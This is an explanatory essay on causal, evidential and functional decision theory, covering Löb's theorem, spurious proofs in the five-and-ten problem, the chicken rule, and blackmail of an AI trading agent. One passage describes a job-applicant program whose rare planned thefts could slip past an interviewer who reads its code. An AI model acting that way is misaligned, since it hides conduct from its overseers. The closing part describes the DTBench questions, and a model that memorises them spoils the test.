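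Suppose that L is true and she asserts it. L and the past together entail that she asserts it, so if she had denied it, L would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose that she denies L but would have been right to assert it. L and the same past then entail that she asserts it. Since she actually denies it, L is false and her denial is correct. So she would be right to deny L whenever she would be right to assert it, and CDT never rates asserting L above denying it, however strong her evidence for L.

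### Repairs to causal decision theory

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two ways to stop the truth of L from varying with the scientist's choice. The first allows impossible worlds, where L and the past are as they actually are but she does something they rule out. If L is true, denying it would then have been a mistake. The second redescribes her options as bets on whether L holds in the actual world. Although L is false in the nearest world where she denies it, her bet is still about the actual world. Either way, CDT recommends that she assert L if she thinks it is more likely true than false.

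The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr instead let the past vary and keep the laws fixed. Williamson and Sandgren object that CDT would then permit a historian of the universe to deny a past state she is almost certain of.

Their own repairs make it easier for a CDT agent to bet on the impossible. Imagine a bet that costs her $10 if she takes it and pays her $100 if she doesn't take it. She gets nothing for turning it down. In the redescribed version, what she actually does stays fixed while she imagines doing something else, so if b is her credence that she will take the bet, she values taking it at

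−10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b

If she thinks she probably won't bet, then under CDT she should bet. Williamson and Sandgren therefore add a rule that an agent should disregard any outcome she knows would break the actual laws, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Under this rule, she ignores the $100. In the bet on the past, she ignores both $10 outcomes and keeps her arm down.

Kment proposes one solution to both bets, in which an agent holds fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. In a deterministic world, if those facts allow her to raise her arm, P is false and raising it loses $1. If they allow her to keep it down, P is true and keeping it down wins $1. In the bet on the laws, she usually asserts L, though Kment describes special evidence that would make denying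 L better.

The two repairs disagree when a coin gives the agent another way to win. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails. Raising her arm pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning doesn't require a broken law for either act, so Williamson and Sandgren's rule disregards nothing. If p is her probability for P, the rule values raising her arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down at 0.6p, so she raises it. But P is false whenever she raises her arm and true whenever she keeps it down, so her chance of winning is actually 40% if she raises it and 60% if she keeps it down, which are the figures Kment's theory gives.

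The drawback is that Kment's agent in effect follows EDT if she is certain that the past determines her act and CDT if she is certain that it doesn't. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and gives box B an even chance of being full. If she thinks the past gives one of her acts a 99.99% chance, two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. If she becomes certain of determinism, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities also change abruptly, because under determinism the only act the past allows is the one she performs. That explains the change but would not satisfy Soares, who objects to advice that changes sharply between near-certainty and certainty.

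Joyce defends CDT's verdict on a version of the past bet in which the agent isn't certain of determinism. He argues that she has no real choice if the past settles what she does, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it doesn't. Kment answers with a bet on determinism. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should apparently bet against determinism even if she is nearly certain of it.

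### What the FDT formula suggests

Kment compares EDT with versions of CDT, as do Williamson and Sandgren. The FDT verdicts below are derived from its formula, not taken from a published result.

In the bet on the past, P is the proposition that yesterday's universe and the laws entail that the agent keeps her arm down. That entailment runs through her decision function, so P depends on the function's output, as an accurate forecast does. Her graph should therefore have an arrow from the function to P. Setting the output to "raise" makes P false and loses $1, and setting it to "keep down" makes P true and wins $1. The FDT agent therefore keeps her arm down, as the EDT agent does.

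The law L doesn't depend on the functional decision theorist's function, so she gives it the same probability whichever output she considers, and she asserts it. She supposes that the past and the laws are the same and that her function returns something else, so she doesn't have to imagine a miracle. What she supposes is impossible in much the same way as Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds.

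FDT does less well if the bet names a particular past state, as in a version Williamson and Sandgren use, instead of describing what the past entails. Let H be a complete state of the universe yesterday, and suppose the agent knows that H and L together entail that she keeps her arm down, and that otherwise the past entails that she raises it. The bet is on whether H and L are both true, with the same payoffs as before. The output of her function affects what follows from H, but there is no obvious reason to think it affects whether the universe was in H. Without an arrow from that output to H, an FDT agent calculates as a CDT agent does, raises her arm and loses $1, while an EDT agent keeps hers down and wins $1.

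A defender of FDT could add an arrow to H because H helps to entail the output. But L helps to entail it too, so by the same argument the laws of nature would depend on the agent's choice, which would remove the reason for asserting L. The defender could instead say that the problem misdescribes the agent. If she would raise her arm whatever the past was like, H and L don't entail that she keeps it down. The description could then be true of her only in a universe where H or L is false, and the defender would say that raising her arm in such a universe saves her $9. An evidentialist can answer that nobody who fits the description has ever kept her arm down and lost $10. FDT agents use the same kind of argument against two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

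## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

An agent can learn what she will choose from an oracle or a deterministic law, and a computer program may be able to work out its choice from its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show what can then go wrong. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It should obviously take the $10, but some sensible-looking programs take the $5, and more thinking doesn't correct the mistake.

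The LessWrong page *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the mistake. An agent supposes that it takes the $5. Because it knows that it always takes the larger sum, it infers that $5 must be more than $10, so it takes the $5. This argument is easy to dismiss, since 5 is less than 10 whatever the agent does, but every step of the formal version is valid.

### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs. The universe program pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 and $5 if it takes the $5. The agent program has the universe's source code and its own. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10.

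In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If an agent leaves the $10 on the table, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars."

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

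1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

Showing that P has a proof also requires Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent's system can prove that conditional by carrying out the five steps, so it can prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof.

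Löb showed that a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the statements P that it can prove anyway. An article in the journal Inference explains why this is surprising. Everything that a sound system proves is true, so the conditional holds for every statement P, and one might expect the system to be able to prove this about itself.

His argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself, "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. The system can then prove both S and that S is provable, and from these it can prove P. We are assuming that if P is provable, it is true, so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P. That is S itself, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, P follows.

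This argument requires only ordinary assumptions about knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three: an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows that it knows each thing it knows, and knows whatever it can prove. If such an agent can form self-referring sentences and also believes that whatever it knows is true, it ends up believing every statement.

Löb's theorem can also produce good results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the program DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DupocBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent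 will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though this seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. If there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, each copy finds it and cooperates. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists. Andrew Critch and others established this result earlier, and Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean 4, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically.

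DupocBot and the five-and-ten agent both act on a proof that is valid because they act on it. DupocBot does well because its programmer made it cooperate when it finds the proof, whereas the five-and-ten agent takes $5 when it finds its proof.

### No value or every value

An EDT agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't assign an expected value to taking it. A proof-searching agent with the same certainty can prove many conflicting values for taking it, including $0, $10 and a million dollars. Its choice depends on which of these proofs it uses.

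The certainty also has a different source. The EDT agent in the cosmic ray case had to start out extremely confident that she would take the smaller sum. The five-and-ten agent has no initial opinion about what it will do and derives its choice from its source code, so we can't blame the loss on a strange belief it started with.

A program can never be certain that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this doubt doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Occasional exploration helps more, as it did in the cosmic ray case, but only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure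 of what it will do.

Exploration can still mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that the program would commit only as a rare experiment. The program could learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable, but the interviewer wouldn't hire a program that planned to steal regularly.

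### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in writing their agent, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what the two acts pay and choose the act that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because proving that each bill pays its face value is very easy. But if someone replaced the universe with a more complicated program that provably pays the same amounts, genuine proofs would become longer. Spurious proofs would barely lengthen, because they don't depend on working through the universe's calculations, so the agent might find one of them first.

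Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when this happens for one class of agents. These agents follow Vladimir Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory (UDT), the forerunner of FDT. The agent proves a statement about what each act pays and then takes the act with the highest payoff. The bad argument begins by supposing it is provable that the agent takes the $5. Then it is also provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 pays nothing. If the agent finds that proof before any other about the $10, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it, and by Löb's theorem it is provable that the agent takes the $5.

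The argument depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Even if a spurious proof exists, the agent might find the genuine one first. If the order didn't matter, the same argument would also show that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So an agent can be worse off for knowing the order in which it searches.

To get a precise result, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle that answers whether any given statement is provable. For each act, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove it will get if it takes the act. If the agent provably won't take the act, it can prove this for every payoff on the list, so it records the first. Otherwise, it records the true payoff.

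Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with $5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with $0. If it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, so it doesn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with $10, the agent takes the $10.

The agent always chooses well if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. It then records that payoff for any act it provably won't take. It must therefore take either that act, which a sound proof system rules out, or another act that really pays the maximum. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best choice for every possible set of payoffs.

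### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had already suggested a more direct fix. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some act. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose an agent with this rule could prove it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, and its formal system would have proved something false. A sound system never does that, so no such proof exists and the agent never has to act on the rule. Without that proof, the agent can't conclude that taking the $10 pays nothing merely because it won't take the $10. It has to work out what the universe program pays, and it takes the $10. The agent resembles Dorst's machine with the two lights, except that it falsifies only claims about what it won't do.

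Benson-Tilsen's best-first lists work in much the same way, and he takes his result as some evidence that an agent able to prove everything provable may have to restrict its self-knowledge. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and because it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version has the agent take any act it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

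The chicken rule doesn't stop every bad argument that uses Löb's theorem either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a case called Troll Bridge, in which an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses while its logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing ends badly. If it crossed anyway, its logic would have to be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would end badly. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing ends badly, so it doesn't cross, although its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe. An agent with the chicken rule can reason the same way, because it would cross despite the proof only if it had also proved that it wouldn't cross.

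One proposed remedy is for the agent to stop using ordinary conditionals to work out what would happen. It could then accept that its crossing implies an explosion without concluding that crossing would cause one. This blocks the argument, but the agent needs another way to work out what would happen if it crossed.

### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wrote that no formal method for reasoning about logically impossible acts was yet good enough for decision theory. Their paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examines two ways to make UDT precise.

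The first uses a graph that includes a variable for the output of the agent's algorithm, as FDT does. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copies its act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and a random variable, the values are

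cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates, but someone had to draw the arrow from its algorithm to the opponent. Given a detailed description of the world in terms of transistors or particles, the agent would have to recognise that some of them run its own algorithm, perhaps in another programming language or in disguised form. It would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects other algorithms. An opponent that copies the agent is an easy case. It is much less clear how the change should affect an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or one that uses a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein have no such rule, so their graph method is incomplete.

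The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an act that provably leads to each, and returns the first such act it finds. Against an exact copy, it finds no act that provably leads to 3, then finds that cooperating provably leads to 2, and cooperates. It does not need to locate the copy, because any proof about the outcome already takes the copy into account.

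This procedure needs an oracle for provability, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best act rather than write a practical program. It also needs a proof that some act leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the world contains chance events, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will recommend.

Their longer paper adds a game from Slepnev in which being a better predictor hurts. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, they get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT agents predict well writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this, writes 1 and gets $1.

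The more basic failure appears when we ask about an algorithm other than UDT. Suppose that High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1, and consider a program that always returns Low. We can prove that this program doesn't return Medium, so we can also prove that if it returns Medium, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it concludes that Medium is the program's best act. A UDT agent avoids this mistake when it applies the procedure to itself, because searching from best to worst works like the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein dismiss this success as "self-referential trickery" that doesn't explain what would happen if the program returned High. They wonder whether the question makes sense, and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

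Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty. The agent would calculate its expected payoff conditional on its algorithm returning a certain act. If it knows that the algorithm won't return that act, the condition has probability zero, and UDT has EDT's original problem.

### What FDT agents should suppose

The FDT formula needs a graph as input, and choosing that graph requires an answer to the question these attempts leave open. The graphs for the homeowner and the hitchhiker were plausible, but nobody derived them from a general definition of logical counterfactuals. For the bet on a particular past state, it wasn't even clear which arrows to draw.

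Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. But nobody has settled that conjecture, whereas the five-and-ten agent may already have proved which bill it will take. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Imagining this would seem just as sensible after someone proved that P doesn't equal NP. The example suggests that some logical counterfactuals are meaningful, but it doesn't provide a rule for evaluating them.

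Scott Garrabrant suggested that, roughly, a result counts as a real consequence of a supposition if it has a short proof from that supposition and any refutation of the supposition is much longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which act 1 pays 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't, while any other act pays 5. Suppose the agent takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 pays 10. If it takes act 1, arithmetic proves that it gets 10, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic is then inconsistent, so act 1 pays nothing. This proof is short, but it is hard to believe that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took act 1.

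In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose anything impossible. He suggests that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so the supposition is consistent. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that matters. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason for assuming that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and stays certain under every supposition.

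Schwarz's suggestion avoids the contradiction and works well for a predictor, because an accurate driver would have noticed if the traveller were the kind of person who pays. It is harder to apply to an agent playing against a copy of itself. If we imagine a different kind of agent in its place, we still have to decide whether to change the copy too. A program that knows its own source code would also have to imagine that its code was different, and there are many ways to change code so that it returns "$10".

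Schwarz also worries about how much changes when an agent supposes that FDT recommends a certain act, since this changes what every FDT agent does in that problem, at any place or time. He imagines someone who would be miserable as a parent but values existing, and who believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, she might never have been born, so if she follows FDT, she has a child and is miserable. It is also unclear whether an FDT agent should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

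He also objects that the supposition makes her probabilities incoherent. Presumably she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that her supposition is false. Under ordinary probability theory, she can't be certain of the axioms while denying what they imply.

### Logical induction and newer proposals

Demski thinks that logical induction largely answers the objection about incoherent probabilities. A logical inductor can be confident in the axioms before it is confident in everything they imply, so it can give a positive probability to a claim that is in fact contradictory. But Demski thinks conditioning on such a claim is closer to EDT than to FDT, because the agent learns what tends to be true when its algorithm returns "$10", not what would be true if it did. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats spurious proofs and the errors of these agents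 as the same problem, with random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents logical induction, leaves open whether its reasoners have good beliefs about logically impossible situations.

Demski concedes that the lack of a definition would seem damning to FDT if other theories could do without one. Demski thinks EDT can't, unless its defenders show that an agent can never deduce its own act. Demski once argued that CDT also needs logical counterfactuals, because physics is mathematics, but has withdrawn that argument. This leaves CDT with an advantage, because its interventions are well defined once someone has described the physical system, even if they break a physical law.

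Another approach is to let agents learn from their rewards. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) considers agents that face decisions repeatedly and can't work out every logical truth. Such an agent keeps testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follows those that lead to the rewards they predict. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and you will get $10" would pass every test, so the agent should learn to follow it without defining what would have happened if it had chosen differently. An agent that faces the choice only once can't learn this way.

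*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the undefined fraction. An agent that considers an act to which its policy gives probability zero infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. It then calculates an expected payoff from its prior probabilities over other universes. With this rule, two players can both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither expects to gain by defecting. The five-and-ten agent would also get a definite value for the $10, but that value could still lead it to choose wrongly. If it thinks that agents take the $10 mostly in universes where a cosmic ray has damaged them, it will take the $5.

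In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) finds that the field still lacks a unified modelling language and proposes one based on structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others. Under Sjölander's own theory, an agent chooses the option with the highest utility according to her subjective model of what would happen under each choice, which makes it explicit that the suppositions are hers. But the five-and-ten agent already has such a model, and it predicts that taking the $10 would yield nothing.

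## When someone else writes the description

The five-and-ten agent works out for itself what it will do. In most of the earlier cases somebody else tells the agent, and whether the statement could be wrong depends on who makes it. A philosopher who writes that an agent takes the $100 only after being hit by a cosmic ray can't be mistaken, because the philosopher is making the case up. An agent who would act differently isn't the one in the story. If a stranger says the same thing to someone standing in front of the money, he may well be mistaken or lying. The listener should treat his claim as testimony and believe it only as far as she has reason to trust him.

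In the MIRI exchange, Soares describes controlling an EDT agent by "telling it specific facts about itself". But he stipulates that the agent in his problem already knows the fact. A stranger would have to convince her of it, and few witnesses are reliable enough about anything to do that. If the ray hits once in a million choices, she takes the $1 only if she thinks the probability that she normally takes the $100 is below about nine in a million. If she starts with no idea which sum she normally takes, the stranger has to be about 110,000 times likelier to say she normally takes the $1 when that is true than when it is false.

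So under EDT, such claims affect an agent only through what she comes to believe. As Sjölander describes it, the agent's model exists before the act and causes it, and the facts may then match the model that produced them. Someone she trusts can therefore mislead her without lying. Either of two opposite beliefs about the ray would come true if an EDT agent held it, so he can tell her either one and be right. If he gets to keep whatever she leaves behind, he will choose the one that makes her leave the $100, and anyone who checked his record would find no false statements.

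CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whatever he says. They don't need to decide whether he is lying, because their choice determines whether his statement is true.

An FDT agent is exposed to a different kind of claim, about who has predicted her. Suppose a showman sets up Newcomb's problem and says that he is a perfect predictor. If he is lying, box B is always empty and he pockets any $1,000 that people leave behind. Let r be the agent's probability that he is honest. For EDT and FDT agents alike, the options are worth

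one box: 1,000,000r

both boxes: 1,000

FDT and EDT agents leave the $1,000 for a man who claims to be Newcomb's predictor if they think there is more than one chance in a thousand that he is honest. A CDT agent takes both boxes, so a dishonest man makes nothing from her, but an honest predictor wouldn't give her the million either. The EDT agent is also willing to pay for good news that her payment doesn't cause. For example, an EDT homeowner might get a letter about termites that asks for $1,000, in an area where one house in ten has them. If she gives even a 1% chance that the letter comes from the honest predictor rather than a crook who writes to everybody, she expects about $1,800 less damage if she pays.

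### A scene the blackmailer has to imagine first

In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty, gets hold of its source code and can predict it perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. After releasing it, she would send the agent a message proving that the virus is out and demanding $100 million. The virus would stay dormant for a day, and the agent could stop it only by wiring her the money in that time. But she is cautious, and will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

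The three theories recommend the same choices here as in mechanical blackmail. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. An FDT agent would refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus.

Before she can decide, the researcher has to imagine the agent reading her message with the virus already running. She doesn't yet know whether this situation will occur, because that depends on what the agent would do in it. As with the honest letter, what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs can determine what happens to the agent.

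Deterrence here depends on what the researcher wants. In XOR blackmail, honesty stops the predictor from sending a letter that its reader would make false. Nothing of that sort stops this researcher from releasing the virus on an agent that will refuse. She would just lose $150 million by doing it. If she thinks the agent will pay with probability x, then releasing the virus is worth, in millions,

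100x − 150(1 − x) = 250x − 150

This is positive only if x is above 60%, so even a risk-neutral researcher would leave alone an agent that decided by a coin toss she couldn't predict.

As in mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent should pay if the researcher is too likely to target refusers anyway. If she always targets payers and targets refusers with probability u, refusing costs 150u in expectation and paying costs 100, so the agent should pay when u is above two thirds. The threshold in mechanical blackmail is one in a thousand.

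Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent, if asked what kind of agent to build, would itself build one that refuses. It pays only because, when it makes its own choice, it takes as given that the virus has already been released.

### Code stolen before the agent could commit

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a second case, retro blackmail, to show that letting the agent bind itself in advance isn't enough to repair CDT. The virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After she gets the code, and before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. She knows this, so she has to predict from the original code whether the agent will install it.

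A CDT agent turns the patch down. The researcher is studying a copy, and nothing the agent does now can cause the copy to behave differently. Let c be its probability that her study of the old code shows an agent that would pay. In millions, its expected losses are

with the patch: 150c

without the patch: 100c

With the patch, the agent would refuse to pay, and would suffer the crash if the researcher had wrongly expected it to pay. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently set c to 1, and would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch. The researcher reads the old code, foresees this, and releases the virus.

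They say that EDT has similar trouble with self-modification, but by its own formula EDT does better than CDT here. An EDT agent has seen no virus when it considers the patch, and installing it is strong evidence that the researcher foresaw the agent doing so. The EDT agent would therefore pay almost $100 million for the patch. An FDT agent doesn't need the patch because it would refuse to pay the researcher anyway.

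| Agent | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays $100 million | Declines the patch, pays $100 million |
| CDT, choosing a policy before observing anything | Would refuse, loses nothing | Pays $100 million |
| EDT | Pays $100 million | Installs the patch, loses nothing |
| FDT | Would refuse, loses nothing | Would refuse, loses nothing |

Soares admits that this can't persuade a committed CDT agent. CDT is consistent, and he thinks no argument would make a true CDT agent want to use another theory for problems that began in its past. The case can persuade only people who are undecided and find the result bad.

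Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pseudonymous blogger who wrote *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, is among those it doesn't persuade. In the blog's example, a reliable predictor blackmails people for $100 if and only if they would pay. Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog separates useful dispositions from rational acts. It is better to be someone who refuses, but once the blackmail has begun, it is rational to hand over $100 rather than have your life ruined. This reply is reasonable for counterfactual blackmail, where a CDT agent with enough warning would acquire the disposition to refuse. It is less convincing for retro blackmail, because there, under CDT, the agent should also not acquire that disposition and should pay to avoid acquiring it.

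### Is the agent the one being imagined?

Refusing looks odd if you start from the fact that the virus is out. Soares and Fallenstein try to make it seem less odd by saying that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. Some defenders of FDT go further and argue that the agent really can't tell.

If they are right, even a CDT agent may refuse. Let s be its probability of being a simulation that the researcher is running, and suppose it cares about what the real agent loses. A simulated refusal causes the researcher to keep the virus to herself. In millions, the expected losses are

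refusing: 150(1 − s)

paying: 100

The agent refuses if s is above one third. The decision is easier for an EDT agent that is sure the researcher never errs, because only a simulated agent could look at the virus and refuse.

Bentham's Bulldog makes two objections. First, the agent knows it is not the simulation, because it is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Second, decision theorists usually assume that the agent is self-interested. If a self-interested agent is the simulation, it should care about what happens to the simulation, not to a trader outside it.

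The second objection is serious. As in Bomb, a selfish agent has no reason to act for the real agent's benefit, so it pays whatever s is. A defender can answer that she would care about the real agent, but then her refusal depends on her values, and an agent with other values should pay.

The appeal to consciousness refutes someone who claims not to know whether she is the agent or the model, but it doesn't affect the FDT calculation, which doesn't use s. If consciousness affected what the agent did, an unconscious model would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and the researcher wouldn't be a perfect predictor. If it has no effect, the model goes through the same steps as the agent, including "I am conscious, so the virus is real", and reaches the same answer. That reasoning is sound for the agent and unsound for the model, but the researcher acts on the answer they share.

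*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) raises a related complaint about Bomb. Defenders of FDT sometimes say that an agent who takes Left helps a vast number of other versions of herself, who find no bomb. The paper replies that we have no reason to think these other versions exist. That seems right about Bomb, but the blackmail cases don't depend on other versions of the agent. They need only one forecast, which the researcher really does make.

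Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is usually no fact about whether that forecast depends on the agent's function. The researcher's method won't be exactly the agent's algorithm, and it is unclear whether her method would have given a different output in the mathematically impossible case where the agent's algorithm did. Bentham's Bulldog also borrows MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on what people in that country mean by the sign. A commenter answered that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the critique, concedes that FDT may have problems with its definitions but maintains that well-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

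This difficulty matters in practice to a blackmail victim. If a blackmailer runs the victim's own code, what he does depends on how the victim decides. Bentham's Bulldog imagines the opposite extreme in Newcomb's problem, a predictor who checks only whether you had a professor who took two boxes. An FDT agent takes both boxes there, and by the same reasoning would pay a blackmailer who chose victims that way, since refusing wouldn't deter him. Most real blackmailers fall between these extremes, and the FDT formula doesn't specify where a given one falls.

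### When the description is simply true

Suppose the trading agent doesn't know who wrote the virus. With probability b, the author predicts her victims' responses perfectly and spares those who would refuse. Otherwise she is careless and releases the virus on everyone. A policy of refusing costs $150(1 − b) million on average and a policy of paying costs $100 million, so an FDT agent refuses if b is above one third. If b is one half, refusing costs $75 million, $25 million less than paying.

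But an agent with this policy gets the message only from careless authors. Every time it reads that the virus is out, the message is clearly true, its refusal has deterred nobody, and it loses $50 million more than it had to. Bomb is the same situation, except that the agent dies instead of losing the extra $50 million, and is far less likely to face the choice.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a more gruesome example. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you if and only if she expects that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake and live for thirty years. Should you now cut off your leg? If being awake is worth V and losing the leg costs L, the FDT agent compares

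cutting it off: 0.999(V − L)

keeping it: 0.001V

She cuts off the leg unless it is worth more than about 99.9% of everything she gained by waking. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but there is no driver to repay, so anyone who thinks the traveller should pay because she owes the driver can't give that reason here. Thirty years of ordinary life also make it hard to treat her being awake as still undecided.

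An FDT agent doesn't dispute every unwelcome fact. If the virus had escaped through a faulty switch, its release would not depend on anyone's forecast, and the agent would pay to stop it. But the agent could mistake one case for the other. If it wrongly attributes an accident to a forecast, it will refuse to pay for a remedy it needs. The wording of the problem may not prevent this mistake, because careless authors can easily copy the phrasing of careful ones.

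### What language models do with such problems

A language model receives every decision problem as text someone else wrote, and can tell only from the wording whether a sentence is a stipulation or a claim. Researchers have mostly studied which decision theory the models' answers fit instead.

In December 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that they found models were more likely to take one box if they were better at reasoning about decision theory, and if they were more capable in general. The models they tested are now well out of date, but researchers still use the questions, under the name DTBench. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, counts 537 questions, of which 407 have a correct answer and 130 ask for the model's own view. One question, which appears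 in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she plays the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. By doing so, she would be paying not to look, like the EDT agent in Optional Newcomb.

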